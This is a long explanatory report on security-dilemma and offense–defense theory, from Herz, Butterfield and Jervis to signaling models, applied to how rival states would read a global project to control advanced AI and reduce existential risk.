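# The security dilemma and offense–defense theory applied to the security of civilization

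## What the security dilemma is and what a project to secure humanity would involve

In a security dilemma, many of the things one party does to make itself safer make others less safe. The idea comes from the study of international relations. For example, a government that fears attack might build warships or a railway to its frontier. Its neighbors see these but cannot know what it plans to do with them, so they arm too. The first government then takes their new arms as proof that it had reason to worry. Scholars call this series of defensive reactions a spiral, and it can lead two governments into war even when each wanted only to keep what it had.

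Offense–defense theory developed later from the same work. Its central claim is that the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on how hard it is to attack and seize something compared with protecting and holding it. Both theories began with states and their armies, but they also apply to a newer kind of proposal. Some people who study the risk of human extinction have proposed that a government, alliance or world body should organize the protection of humanity as a whole. Such a protector would need very powerful tools, and everyone else would have to decide how to interpret them.

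### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that interact without a higher authority to enforce agreements or protect them. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, by which they don't mean disorder. People in such groups worry that others will attack, subject, dominate or annihilate them. To escape the power of others, people gather power themselves, which makes the others less secure and compels them to prepare for the worst. Since nobody in such a world can ever feel entirely safe, there is no natural point at which they would stop gathering power. Herz thought this predicament was as old as human society and that the Cold War was only its most extreme case.

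The security dilemma can arise without anyone being wicked. Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, finds the same point in Herz's 1951 book, *Political Realism and Political Idealism*. Herz traced the fear for one's own survival to uncertainty about what others intend, without assuming a universal desire to dominate. He returned to this point repeatedly to distinguish his view from that of Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist of the day.

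The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same conclusion by thinking about how historians change their minds about wars. He observed in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) that people in the middle of a fight see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find that each side was half right, one perhaps too wilful and the other perhaps too proud, and that a predicament had set them at cross-purposes. Butterfield developed the idea in *History and Human Relations* (1951), and his explanation is psychological. Each government knows its own good will but cannot feel the fear it causes, so it can think of no innocent reason for the other side to arm.

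A 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO illustrates the mechanism. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) quotes an exchange in which Senator Tom Connally suggested that no nation need fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and added the biblical remark about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty could only mean that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

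Jervis also supplied the definition given at the start, which is now in common use. It says "many" because some security measures don't threaten others. A householder can put bars on the windows or move to a safer street without alarming the neighbors. Such harmless measures are harder to find between states. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size also threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, may well have been sincere when he told the Japanese between the wars that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, but the ships could still threaten Japan.

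Herz and Butterfield disagreed about whether understanding the security dilemma helps. Butterfield thought it did not. He called the dilemma irreducible, and in *History and Human Relations* he gives no hope that statesmen will overcome their mutual suspicion. *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026) points out that he ultimately traced the dilemma to universal human sin, which no conference or exchange of views will remove. Herz was more hopeful and, according to Nicholas Wheeler's *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), believed that two adversaries could each come to see the other's hostile conduct as a defensive response to their own.

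The end of the Cold War gives Herz some support, because at least one leader came to understand the other side's fear. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, describe how Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, began to understand that Soviet forces frightened the West and offered to remove the most threatening of them. His example does not show that understanding is enough, because he offered concessions as well, and a leader who understood just as well but had nothing he could safely give up might have achieved little. Herz later lost faith that the United States would act on such an understanding once it had no equal in power.

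### Two games and the price of misplaced trust

Jervis sets out the logic with two games. In Rousseau's Stag Hunt, hunters can trap a stag and eat well if every man stays at his post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. To "cooperate" means to stay at the post or to disarm, and to "defect" means to chase the rabbit or to arm. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes as follows.

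| Rank | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Both cooperate | Defect while the other cooperates |
| Second | Defect while the other cooperates | Both cooperate |
| Third | Both defect | Both defect |
| Worst | Cooperate while the other defects | Cooperate while the other defects |

Players' rankings of the outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt differ only in the top two places. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and end with their third choice. But if the game goes on indefinitely, each player would give up the power to cheat provided the other did too, and the problem comes to resemble the Stag Hunt.

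The Stag Hunt is the more disturbing of the two because the hunt can fail even though every hunter most wants it to succeed. A hunter may doubt that his neighbor understands the plan, can resist chasing a rabbit, or trusts a third hunter. If he voices the doubt, he gives the others a reason to leave before he does.

How much trust does a hunter need? Jervis describes a comparison of expected values, and a little algebra makes it exact. Write *p* for the probability that the other player cooperates, and give each outcome a value, with a player's own move first: CC when both cooperate, DC when the player defects against a cooperator, CD for the reverse, DD when both defect. Cooperation is worth it when

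*p* × CC + (1 − *p*) × CD > *p* × DC + (1 − *p*) × DD,

which rearranges to

*p* > (DD − CD) / [(DD − CD) + (CC − DC)].

In a Stag Hunt whose outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst, a player should cooperate if the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If the value of the worst outcome, cooperating alone, falls from 1 to −7, the threshold rises to 90 percent. At −97 it is 99 percent. The order of preferences has not changed, but a partner who was reliable enough before is now too great a risk. Similarly, a hunter who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to take the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and thinks his friends will probably cooperate. This is why Jervis holds that the fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else.

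His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the weapon first. The two camps valued CD differently, which was enough to make them disagree about the policy.

Officials reason in these terms without help from theorists. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson wrote that a British line alone would bring a considerable defensive advantage, a Russian line alone would give Russia a considerable offensive one, and two lines would cancel out, at some expense. He therefore favored building, but he never listed the case in which neither side built. He also treated a railway as defensive if it was British and offensive if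 it was Russian, which illustrates Butterfield's point.

Jervis argues that two conditions do the most to worsen the dilemma: attack has the advantage over defense, and protective forces are hard to tell from attacking ones. He describes four possible worlds, depending on which of these conditions hold. He also includes the vulnerability of the parties, geography, the number of enemies a government expects to face, and leaders' ignorance of the dilemma. Later writers add rapid shifts in power.

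### What the project would contain

Transformative AI is AI that changes economies and military power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such a change is likely to come quickly. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent each year, while AI research effort grows about twenty-fivefold each year. Once AI research effort catches up with human effort, the total grows much faster, and a century of technical progress could happen in a decade. Some of that progress would be in weapons, including engineered pathogens and swarms of drones. The paper illustrates this pace with a version of the last century sped up tenfold, in which the first atomic bomb comes three months after the Manhattan Project begins and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

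The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses "existential security" for a condition in which such risk is low and stays low. Duration matters because even a small risk accumulates if it never falls. At a constant 1 percent a century, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries would be about 37 percent (0.99 to the hundredth power), and it would keep falling toward zero. A project to secure humanity is any organized effort to bring the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a lasting low level. A treaty that holds for only twenty years does not achieve this, though the time it provides may be very valuable.

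Such a project would probably begin with monitoring, since work has to be detected before anyone can stop it. Monitoring might involve inspecting laboratories, checking orders for synthetic DNA, and recording what large data centers are running. Jervis thought that inspection could relieve immediate fears and give warning of danger, but that even a perfect inspection system could not guarantee what a government would want later.

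Computing power can be controlled because the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialized chips, which only a few firms make. Whoever controls the supply chain can therefore influence who trains such systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centers and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries, so that no single holder becomes too strong. This is a sensible guard against a tyrant inside the group, but it gives governments outside the group no more access to chips than they had before.

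Such a project would also include defenses in the ordinary sense, such as vaccines, air filters and early detection against pathogens, and sound software against cyberattack. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* adds AI systems for forecasting, for negotiation between rivals and for automating safety research. It also notes that one party can often speed up the development of protective tools by itself, whereas delaying dangerous capabilities may need consensus.

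Where consensus fails, the project needs some way to stop a laboratory or data center whose owners refuse to stop, such as sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, a military strike. Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if some discovery made mass destruction easy enough, civilization could survive only with extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. A vaccine stockpile frightens hardly anyone, but this power to stop others is the component that most resembles the British navy, because a force that can destroy any data center on earth can also destroy any government ministry.

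### Whom a protector of everyone would threaten

Jervis's definition requires that others become less safe, but a project that prevents human extinction makes everybody safer, so it is unclear who the others would be.

People need security against more than one thing. Herz's list of fears included attack, subjection, domination and annihilation. The tools a project uses to lower the danger of annihilation for everyone could also raise the danger of subjection for many people. A government that expects to lose its independence will not be much reassured by a lower risk of plague.

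States outside the project have the clearest reason to fear it. *The English School, Herbert Butterfield and Diplomacy* (Sharp, 2002) recounts a similar concern that Butterfield raised in the 1950s about what would happen if the United States and Britain decided that only a certain kind of democracy was conducive to peace, and tolerated no other. Butterfield thought the belief false, but his main complaint was that such a policy "would be indistinguishable from a project of Anglo-American domination." The same complaint would apply if they decided that only a certain kind of democracy was fit to hold advanced AI. Herz had already described, in 1942, powers struggling "to dominate the world in order to be secure from the world."

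Sharp questions how general this fear is. In 2002 he observed that the most effective opponents of the United States objected to its values and internal arrangements more than to its power, and he thought it unclear that they would resist a hegemony that worked for, say, sustainable development and the redistribution of wealth. His challenge is conjecture, but it is fair, because people may accept a dominant power whose purposes they share. They would still have to believe that those purposes will last. One of Butterfield's maxims was never to rely on a power's virtue to restrain it when it can misbehave with impunity. Jervis similarly argues that a state made invulnerable by superior strength has a safe base from which to exploit others, who have little they can threaten in return if it behaves badly.

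Weaker members of the project face a less obvious version of the same problem. After the Napoleonic Wars, the Austrian statesman Metternich justified supervising the politics of the Italian states with an argument that Jervis quotes in summary. It holds that every state is sovereign at home, so none may interfere in another. But a state's mistakes at home may disturb its neighbors, which is itself interference, so the great powers must supervise the small ones out of respect for independence. The argument is stronger when applied to laboratories instead of revolutions, because pathogens do cross borders. A small member that accepts it has no obvious point at which to refuse further supervision. Large members are not safe from one another either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of the period.

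Dissidents would lose the ability to flee. Herz wrote in 1951, in a passage that Stirk quotes, that political power had grown until the persecuted could no longer escape into unknown regions or foreign lands. Herz was a German Jew who survived through exile, and he published his study of Nazi international law under a false name to protect his family in Germany. Monitoring that covered every country and looked for small groups working in secret would find people like him along with the makers of pathogens.

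Later generations are the hardest case. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to a policy. Yet existential security has to last, so the instruments that secure it must pass to people whom nobody now alive can choose or check. Later generations will live under those instruments but cannot arm, leave or protest today, so the project can harm them without their taking part in any spiral. The distinction between being harmed and taking part in a spiral matters for all four groups, because a spiral needs a threatened party that can respond. Excluded states can respond with the most force.

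### The order of the tests

Whether such fears would set off a spiral depends on several conditions, taken here in order because the answer to one can make later ones irrelevant. The first is what each side wants. A reviewer in The Spectator objected to Butterfield in 1951 that the power of bad men is never negligible, and if a rival would take from others even when it was safe, reassurance will not end the quarrel. If both sides want only safety, the second condition is how much each doubts the other. Doubt does less harm when defense is easy, so the third is the balance between attack and defense, first in general and then for cyber, biological and drone warfare with advanced AI. The fourth is whether outsiders can tell protection from preparation for domination.

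Those tests treat the distribution of power as fixed. A project that grows stronger every month gives its rivals a reason to strike early, and the threat of mutual destruction may or may not deter them. A central authority could remove the anarchy that Herz started from, and Herz came to think that atomic weapons had left states unable to protect their people. But if that authority were weak or broke down, the dilemma could return among its subjects. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. Judging that claim requires examining the conditions that are supposed to soften the dilemma. The verdict affects how much any of four actual plans for securing humanity could gain from better design.

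## Deciding whether a rivalry is a security dilemma or a conflict of aims

We can classify a rivalry by asking whether the two parties would still clash if each were certain of its own safety. If not, fear was driving them, and reassurance might have helped. If they would still clash, at least one of them wants something the other means to keep, and reassurance won't change that. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, puts the test in historical terms, saying that in a security dilemma the two sides would have avoided much of the conflict if each could have read the other's archives.

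Nobody can run this experiment during the rivalry, and a state's conduct rarely shows which kind of rivalry it is, since hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile act. Jervis therefore describes what scholars should later find in the archives if the rivalry was a security dilemma. Leaders on both sides would have been preoccupied with defense and regretted the strife. They would have passed up chances to expand unless they thought their safety depended on it, while expecting the adversary to seize every such chance. They would also have worried that a reasonable offer would look weak, and suspected that the other side's offers were tricks.

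Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, points out that a state that wants only security may still start a war to get it. A neighbor can therefore be certain of its safety only if it knows that the state has no wish to take anything and is not afraid. The leaders of a project to secure humanity could prove that they don't want to take anything and still alarm everyone if they were visibly afraid of what others might build.

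### Two models with opposite advice

Jervis described two ways in which governments blunder into war in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares them. In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival, believing this will improve the rival's behavior. The rival instead becomes frightened or angry and more willing to use force. The government concludes that its first punishment was too mild and punishes the rival again.

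In the deterrence model, the mistake is to make a concession. The rival believes its threats worked, so it makes more threats and demands. When the government finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it, goes too far and sets off a war. Conciliation is therefore the right policy if the spiral model fits the rivalry, and firmness is right if the deterrence model fits. A government that follows the wrong model makes its situation worse.

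The deterrence model is narrower than deterrence theory as a whole. Glaser's *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992) lists its assumptions: the adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, reads concessions as weakness, and takes weakness on one issue as weakness on all. The adversary also understands that the defender only wants to keep what it has. Much of the argument depends on this last assumption, because an adversary who feels safe will not arm out of fear when the defender does.

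The MIT notes suggest asking whether the rival is an aggressor, whether it knows that it is, and whether the thing it demands would add to its power. A rival that knows it is the aggressor will take any concession as a sign that its bluff has worked. If the concession adds to its power, the rival may also begin to want things it was previously too weak to take. Advanced AI chips would clearly add to a rival's power, while a seat on an inspection committee mostly would not.

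Spirals have more than one cause, and Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* separates tragedies from blunders. In a tragedy, a government knows that its defenses threaten others and expects them to react, but sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera reserves "security dilemma" for these cases. In a blunder, leaders wrongly expect threats to make others give way, or fail to see what others regard as vital. American leaders made the second mistake in 1950, when their forces in Korea approached the Yalu River, by failing to see that China considered it vital to keep those forces away. Butterfield's governments, which cannot feel the fear they cause, are blundering by this definition. Leaders can correct a blunder by studying the other side, but better understanding does not end a tragedy, because the government already knows that its defenses threaten others.

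### Tang's criteria

In *The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis* (2009), Shiping Tang built a stricter definition from the work of Butterfield, Herz and Jervis. For Tang, a true security dilemma requires that the parties live in anarchy, that neither has malign intentions toward the other, and that each accumulates some power, which unavoidably includes some ability to attack. Fear, a spiral and a tragic war may follow, but how far the situation escalates depends on psychological conditions and on material ones such as geography.

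The requirement about intentions excludes the most cases. Tang counts a government as malign if it deliberately threatens others, even if it hopes to become safer that way. He therefore rejects the "imperialist's security dilemma," political scientist Jack Snyder's term for the trouble a power gets into when it wants both security and expansion at its neighbors' expense. He also objects to using "spiral" and "security dilemma" as synonyms, since two would-be conquerors can drive each other into an arms race without any misunderstanding. In 1939, Poland faced a threat from Nazi Germany, not a security dilemma.

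A strict definition keeps the concept from covering every quarrel, but a government cannot tell from it whether reassurance would work. In what Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma, both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety but still cannot get that safety. This can happen when each side feels safe only with the larger army, or when one side's leaders believe, as a minister to Catherine the Great did, that a state which stops growing begins to rot. Conciliating such leaders may be as fruitless as appeasing a conqueror, even though their motives are defensive. So in addition to the opening question, a government needs to ask whether each side could become sure of its safety on terms the other could accept.

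### Schweller's objection and Glaser's reply

Randall Schweller attacked the whole approach in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias: What Security Dilemma?* (1996). He argued that if every state wanted only security, none would have much to fear or any reason to arm. Fear makes sense only if some state really is expansionist, and in that case its neighbors are arming against a real danger and are not caught in a security dilemma. In his view, theorists of the security dilemma struggled to explain why wars happen because they had assumed away the states that cause them.

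Russia's war on Ukraine has given this complaint some force. In *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, Rendall (2022) asks why such daredevil aggression matters so much in world politics, and argues that realists have failed to explain it satisfactorily because they assume states pursue security. Jervis concedes that Nazi Germany was willing to risk its own survival for a chance to shape the world according to its values.

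Schweller's argument depends on security seekers recognizing one another. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser answers that rational uncertainty about motives is enough to produce competition, even without an actual expansionist. For example, suppose two security seekers play the version of the Stag Hunt with the 90 percent threshold, and each sees a 15 percent chance that the other is an expansionist who will arm regardless. Neither can be more than 85 percent sure that the other will cooperate, so both arm.

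Doubt about a neighbor's motives can also change what a security seeker wants. Glaser notes that such a state has no interest in expanding when its neighbor is harmless, but expansion becomes useful if the neighbor is expansionist and the gain would make the state safer. The state's ranking of outcomes then shifts from that of a Stag Hunt to that of a Prisoner's Dilemma. An observer who saw only the ranking might mistake the state for an expansionist.

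This reply shows that innocent states can end up competing, but not how often they do. Schweller could still be right that expansionists started most of the major wars. A likely source of the 15 percent is a history that includes real expansionists.

Glaser also argues that the two camps don't cover every possibility, because a state can be afraid and also want more than safety. He calls states that would expand even if safe "greedy," because "expansionist" in ordinary use also covers states that expand out of fear. In this report, "expansionist" refers only to the states he calls greedy. There are four types of state, depending on whether a state is afraid and whether it would expand even if safe.

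| | Feels safe | Feels insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Security seeker** | Little to manage | Spiral model: reassure |
| **Expansionist** | Deterrence model: stand firm | Deter, and also reduce its fear |

Glaser thinks the older models missed the case in the bottom right-hand cell, an expansionist state that is also frightened. In his view, unilateral concessions to an expansionist that already feels safe are always a mistake, but restraint toward a frightened one can help if the reduction in its fear outweighs the military strength given up. A government therefore has to judge how greedy and how frightened its rival is, and it may have to deter and reassure that rival at the same time. By Tang's criteria this is not a security dilemma, because one party is malign, but reassurance can still do some good.

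### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany's first Navy Law, which Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz steered through parliament in 1898, provided for 19 battleships. A second law in 1900 raised the number to 38. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own large stock. Germany could now compete on more equal terms, and in 1908 it raised its building rate to four of the new large ships a year.

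In 1909, the British Admiralty feared that Germany would have at least 17 modern battleships and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912. After a public outcry, the British government ordered eight in a single year, twice its initial commitment. Germany had nine in the spring of 1912. When war broke out in August 1914, Britain had 29 and Germany had 17.

Much of the Anglo-German naval race looks like a textbook security dilemma. No authority stood above the two governments, and both built ships that could either protect trade or block it. Britain imported much of its food and could not ignore a strong fleet across the North Sea. Germany had a growing overseas trade that the Royal Navy could cut off at will. In the scare of 1909, exaggerated fears of German shipbuilding led Britain to build more ships.

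Tang's remaining criterion, that neither side intends to threaten the other, is harder to apply. In public, Tirpitz justified the fleet as a deterrent, strong enough that Britain would be too weak to face other navies even if it defeated Germany. But in a secret memorandum of June 1897, he had named England as Germany's most dangerous naval enemy and wanted a fleet that would be most powerful between Heligoland and the Thames. He also expected the fleet to make Britain more accommodating about Germany's ambitions overseas. A fleet built to extract concessions is a deliberate threat, which by Tang's standard is enough to disqualify the case as a security dilemma.

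The failed negotiations of 1912 can support either reading. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February to explore a limit on building warships. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany became involved in a war. Britain would promise only to take no part in an unprovoked attack on Germany. A German leader had good reason to want the broader promise whether he feared encirclement by France and Russia or wanted a free hand against them.

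Scholars disagree partly because they stop at different points in the chain of reasons behind a state's actions. Jervis uses the Cuban missile crisis as an example. Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on West Berlin, which sounds offensive, but he wanted that pressure largely to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which sounds defensive. Similarly, Germany wanted Tirpitz's fleet to put pressure on Britain, and wanted that pressure to help Germany become a world power. Many Germans believed, as the historian Fritz Fischer documented, that the only alternative to world power was decline.

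For this reason, evidence that German leaders wanted war in 1914 does not by itself refute the spiral model. In the 1992 article, Glaser argues that a critic must also show that insecurity was not what made them want it. He adds that scholars differ over the quality of German reasoning. Paul Kennedy found faulty analysis beneath Tirpitz's case for the fleet, while Scott Sagan and others think that Germany had strong strategic grounds for its policies. (The belief that attack would win quickly, which also shaped 1914, belongs to the offense–defense balance.)

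Van Evera illustrates both kinds of blunder with the German emperor Wilhelm II, who believed that threats would make others comply and did not understand that Britain considered it vital to stop any one state from dominating the continent. The MIT notes describe Wilhelmine Germany as a neurotic aggressor that forgot its own acts of aggression once they were over. Germany fits best in Glaser's fourth cell, as a frightened expansionist whose behavior helped to create the hostile coalition it feared. Britain comes closer to a security seeker, although it also had a very large empire to keep.

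Eyre Crowe of the British Foreign Office wrote in a January 1907 memorandum that Britain did not need to decide whether Germany was pursuing a plan for supremacy or drifting without one. In either case, he thought, Britain should respect legitimate German interests and yield nothing under pressure. Glaser recommends a similar approach toward a state that is both expansionist and frightened, and notes that uncertainty about which model applies can lead to the same policy. Crowe's policy was a reasonable hedge, but it did not settle how many ships Britain should build.

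### Conflicts of aims in a project to secure humanity

Suppose that other states knew for certain that a project to police advanced AI worldwide would never attack them, seize their territory or overthrow their governments. Some would still object if the project meant to enforce one set of values permanently. It would have to decide what people may build with AI, and those decisions favor some ways of life over others. A liberal coalition might forbid AI systems that censor speech or help a ruling party stay in power. The government of a one-party state might think such systems essential to a good society and want the global rules to protect them. Each could understand the other perfectly and still reject the other's rules, especially if the rules were designed to last for centuries and the losing side could expect no later chance to change them.

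A conflict over values can easily be called a security problem because "security" is such a broad term. Jervis observes that it may refer to the security of individuals, a regime, a state, or the values that any of them hold dear. If a party considers itself safe only when its values prevail everywhere, its definition of safety already includes a conflict of aims. It is more useful to ask whether each party wants its values protected at home or imposed on everyone. Two parties that want only protection at home can both have it, at least where neither's conduct endangers the other. If either wants its values to govern the whole order, better guarantees will not remove the dispute, and the parties will have to bargain over the values or leave the question open.

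Jervis reached a similar conclusion about the Cold War. He found elements of a deep security dilemma in it, but traced the root of the conflict to a clash of social systems and of preferences about how the world should be ordered. Mutual reassurances could not have ended it without a fundamental change in Soviet policy.

### How a wrong classification shows itself

If the project's leaders mistake a rival's fear for ambition, each new sanction or export control will bring a wider coalition against them or a larger secret program, and officials will say that the last measure was too weak. Leaders can check for this mistake by comparing the timing of the rival's complaints with the project's actions. If the complaints follow particular acts and ease when the project suspends those acts, fear is the more likely cause.

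A state that mistakes a rival's ambition for fear makes repeated concessions, and the rival follows each with a larger demand. These demands increasingly concern things that would make the rival stronger rather than safer. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American correspondent that Western concessions would lead only to further demands. A rival that has learned to expect another retreat may also ignore a final warning.

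Both patterns can mislead. A frightened government may ask for more because the first concession was too small to calm it, and an ambitious one may behave well while it waits. Western leaders took the North Korean invasion of 1950 as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand, but he seems to have approved it only because he thought the risk was low, being convinced that the United States would not resist. A safer test is a concession that lowers the rival's fear without adding to its power, such as letting its inspectors watch the project's own laboratories. A rival that was mainly afraid has reason to soften in return, while one that wanted the laboratories will keep asking for them.

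## Judging how far others will doubt the project's intentions

While the leaders of a project to secure humanity assess their rivals' intentions, those rivals will be asking whether the project's builders seek only safety, and whether the people who control it in thirty years will want the same. A government that wrongly trusts the project may not discover its mistake until the project is too strong to resist.

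### Why intentions are hard to know

Observers can count a country's missiles, but they cannot see its leaders' intentions, and leaders sometimes lie about them. John Mearsheimer, the leading figure in offensive realism, concludes in *The Gathering Storm* (2010) that states can never be certain of each other's intentions. Offensive realism holds that this doubt makes great powers compete even when all of them want only to survive. Future intentions are even harder to know, because nobody can say who will run a country's foreign policy in five or ten years.

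He applies the argument to his own country as well as to China. By his count, the United States had been at war for 14 of the 21 years since the Cold War ended, and in 1996 it sent aircraft carriers to the waters around Taiwan. A Chinese official who judged American forces by their ships or by their record would probably not call them defensive.

Rosato's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015) makes a more detailed case. He defines intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know those plans, and they have reasons to hide them, so outsiders must rely on indirect evidence. Rosato thinks none of it is good enough. Shared ideology did not stop Germany from fighting four other great powers that he counts as liberal in the First World War. Bodies such as the League of Nations did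 not penalize great powers that broke the rules, so joining one proved little. Past conduct is a guide only while the same leader pursues the same goals in the same circumstances. Even hostile behavior is weak evidence, since a peaceful state may act tough to deter attack. Like Glaser, Rosato notes that a security seeker may attack to become safer, so knowing a state's goals does not reveal its plans.

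Most of these arguments show that certainty is impossible, which defenders of reassurance can accept. The dispute is over how much doubt remains and how much a state can tolerate. Mearsheimer's view of Iraq suggests that he too thinks states can tolerate some. In an interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), he agreed that nobody could be sure what would become of Iraqi nuclear weapons in later years. He had still preferred containment to war after comparing their advantages and disadvantages. That comparison depends on estimates of probability, which evidence can change.

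### What behavior can reveal

A government can learn something about a rival's intentions from its actions if security seekers and expansionists tend to act differently. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that two trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. They probably are, because both kinds of player suffer if a partner cheats them, but only an expansionist also gives up a gain by not cheating.

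His model has two rounds. The players first cooperate or defect over something fairly small, then over something that usually matters more. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives the following payoffs for a single round.

| Outcome for the player | Security seeker | Expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Player cheats a cooperator | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
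| Partner cheats the player | −1 | −1 |

Write *t* for each player's trust, meaning the probability that the other is a security seeker, and *α* for the size of the first-round stakes relative to the second. An expansionist who feigns cooperation in the first round gives up *α* on average and gains 2*t* later by cheating a trusting partner. A security seeker who cooperates also gains 2*t* later, from honest cooperation, but gives up only *α*(1 − 2*t*). First-round cooperation therefore separates the two types when

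2*t* ≤ *α* ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*),

with no upper limit once *t* reaches one half. If the stakes are lower than this, expansionists cooperate too and wait for the bigger prize. If they are higher, security seekers don't dare to cooperate.

Some suitable stakes exist at every level of trust above zero, so Kydd believes that two security seekers can always find a way to reassure each other. But the range of suitable stakes can be very narrow. When trust is one in three, *α* can be from about 0.67 to 2. When it is one in ten, *α* must fall between 0.20 and 0.25, and a government that misjudges the stakes even slightly can miss the range.

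Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for up to a dollar in the second round. Each player knew his own type and the chance that his partner was a security seeker. As predicted, security seekers sent a larger share of the cooperative signals at the highest stakes (nearly 85 percent) than at the lowest (under 60 percent). But when the chance of a security-seeking partner was one in three, pairs of security seekers still ended in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, though they knew the exact odds and payoffs, which governments have to guess.

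Real signals also carry a risk that laboratory experiments leave out. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that a state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to prove that it is harmless. An advantage for defense does not solve this problem, because expansionist states then buy defensive forces too, and having such forces no longer distinguishes harmless states from expansionist ones.

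Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, show that even perfect confidence in each other's motives may not be enough.

In one model, two governments each receive a slightly inaccurate reading of whether attack has the advantage. A government whose reading favors attack will arm. One whose reading is barely safe fears that its rival got a worse one, so it arms too, which gives a government with a slightly safer reading a reason to arm. The same reasoning applies to each safer reading in turn, so neither government cooperates, however safe the readings are. The result holds only if a government does not lose too much by arming when the other side cooperates. The governments in the model can only talk, which often does not help, though costly signals might.

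Some kinds of reassurance may be more convincing than others. The dissertation *Getting Your Message Across* argues that policymakers believe foreign leaders' reassurances when those leaders risk their own political position by loosening their control over politics at home. Gorbachev's reforms seem to be an example, but Mearsheimer denies in the 2006 interview that Gorbachev succeeded in signaling good intentions. In his view, the West relaxed because Soviet power collapsed.

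### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a rival should learn from what the builders do. Say the rival begins with a 20 percent suspicion that they are expansionists. It believes that 80 percent of security seekers and 95 percent of expansionists would build such a project. When it sees the project under way, its suspicion becomes

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 0.23.

The rival has learned very little from seeing the project built, since nearly everyone who could build it would. It then checks whether the builders left out the parts they could use for domination. It thinks 60 percent of the security seekers who build would leave them out, but only 5 percent of the expansionists who build would.

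| What the rival sees | Its suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| The builders start the project | 23% |
| They leave out the parts usable for domination | 2.4% |
| They include those parts instead | 41% |

Whether the rival arms depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose arming means a loss of 10, being dominated means a loss of 100, and arming reliably prevents domination. The rival then does better by arming when its suspicion exceeds 10/100, or 10 percent, so at 2.4 percent it has no reason to arm. But if domination would be permanent and mean a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and the same reassured rival arms even though its suspicion of the builders is still 2.4 percent.

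The numbers are invented, so it matters how much they can change before the conclusion does. If arming would work only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2 percent and the rival still arms. If arming is nearly hopeless, it isn't worthwhile, but the rival would still be worried and might consider other ways to stop the project. A second, independent signal as strong as the first would lower the suspicion to about 0.2 percent, well under the threshold. The weakest assumption is that only 5 percent of expansionists would leave the dangerous parts out. If they could easily add the parts later, half of them might leave them out for now, and the suspicion would fall only to 20 percent.

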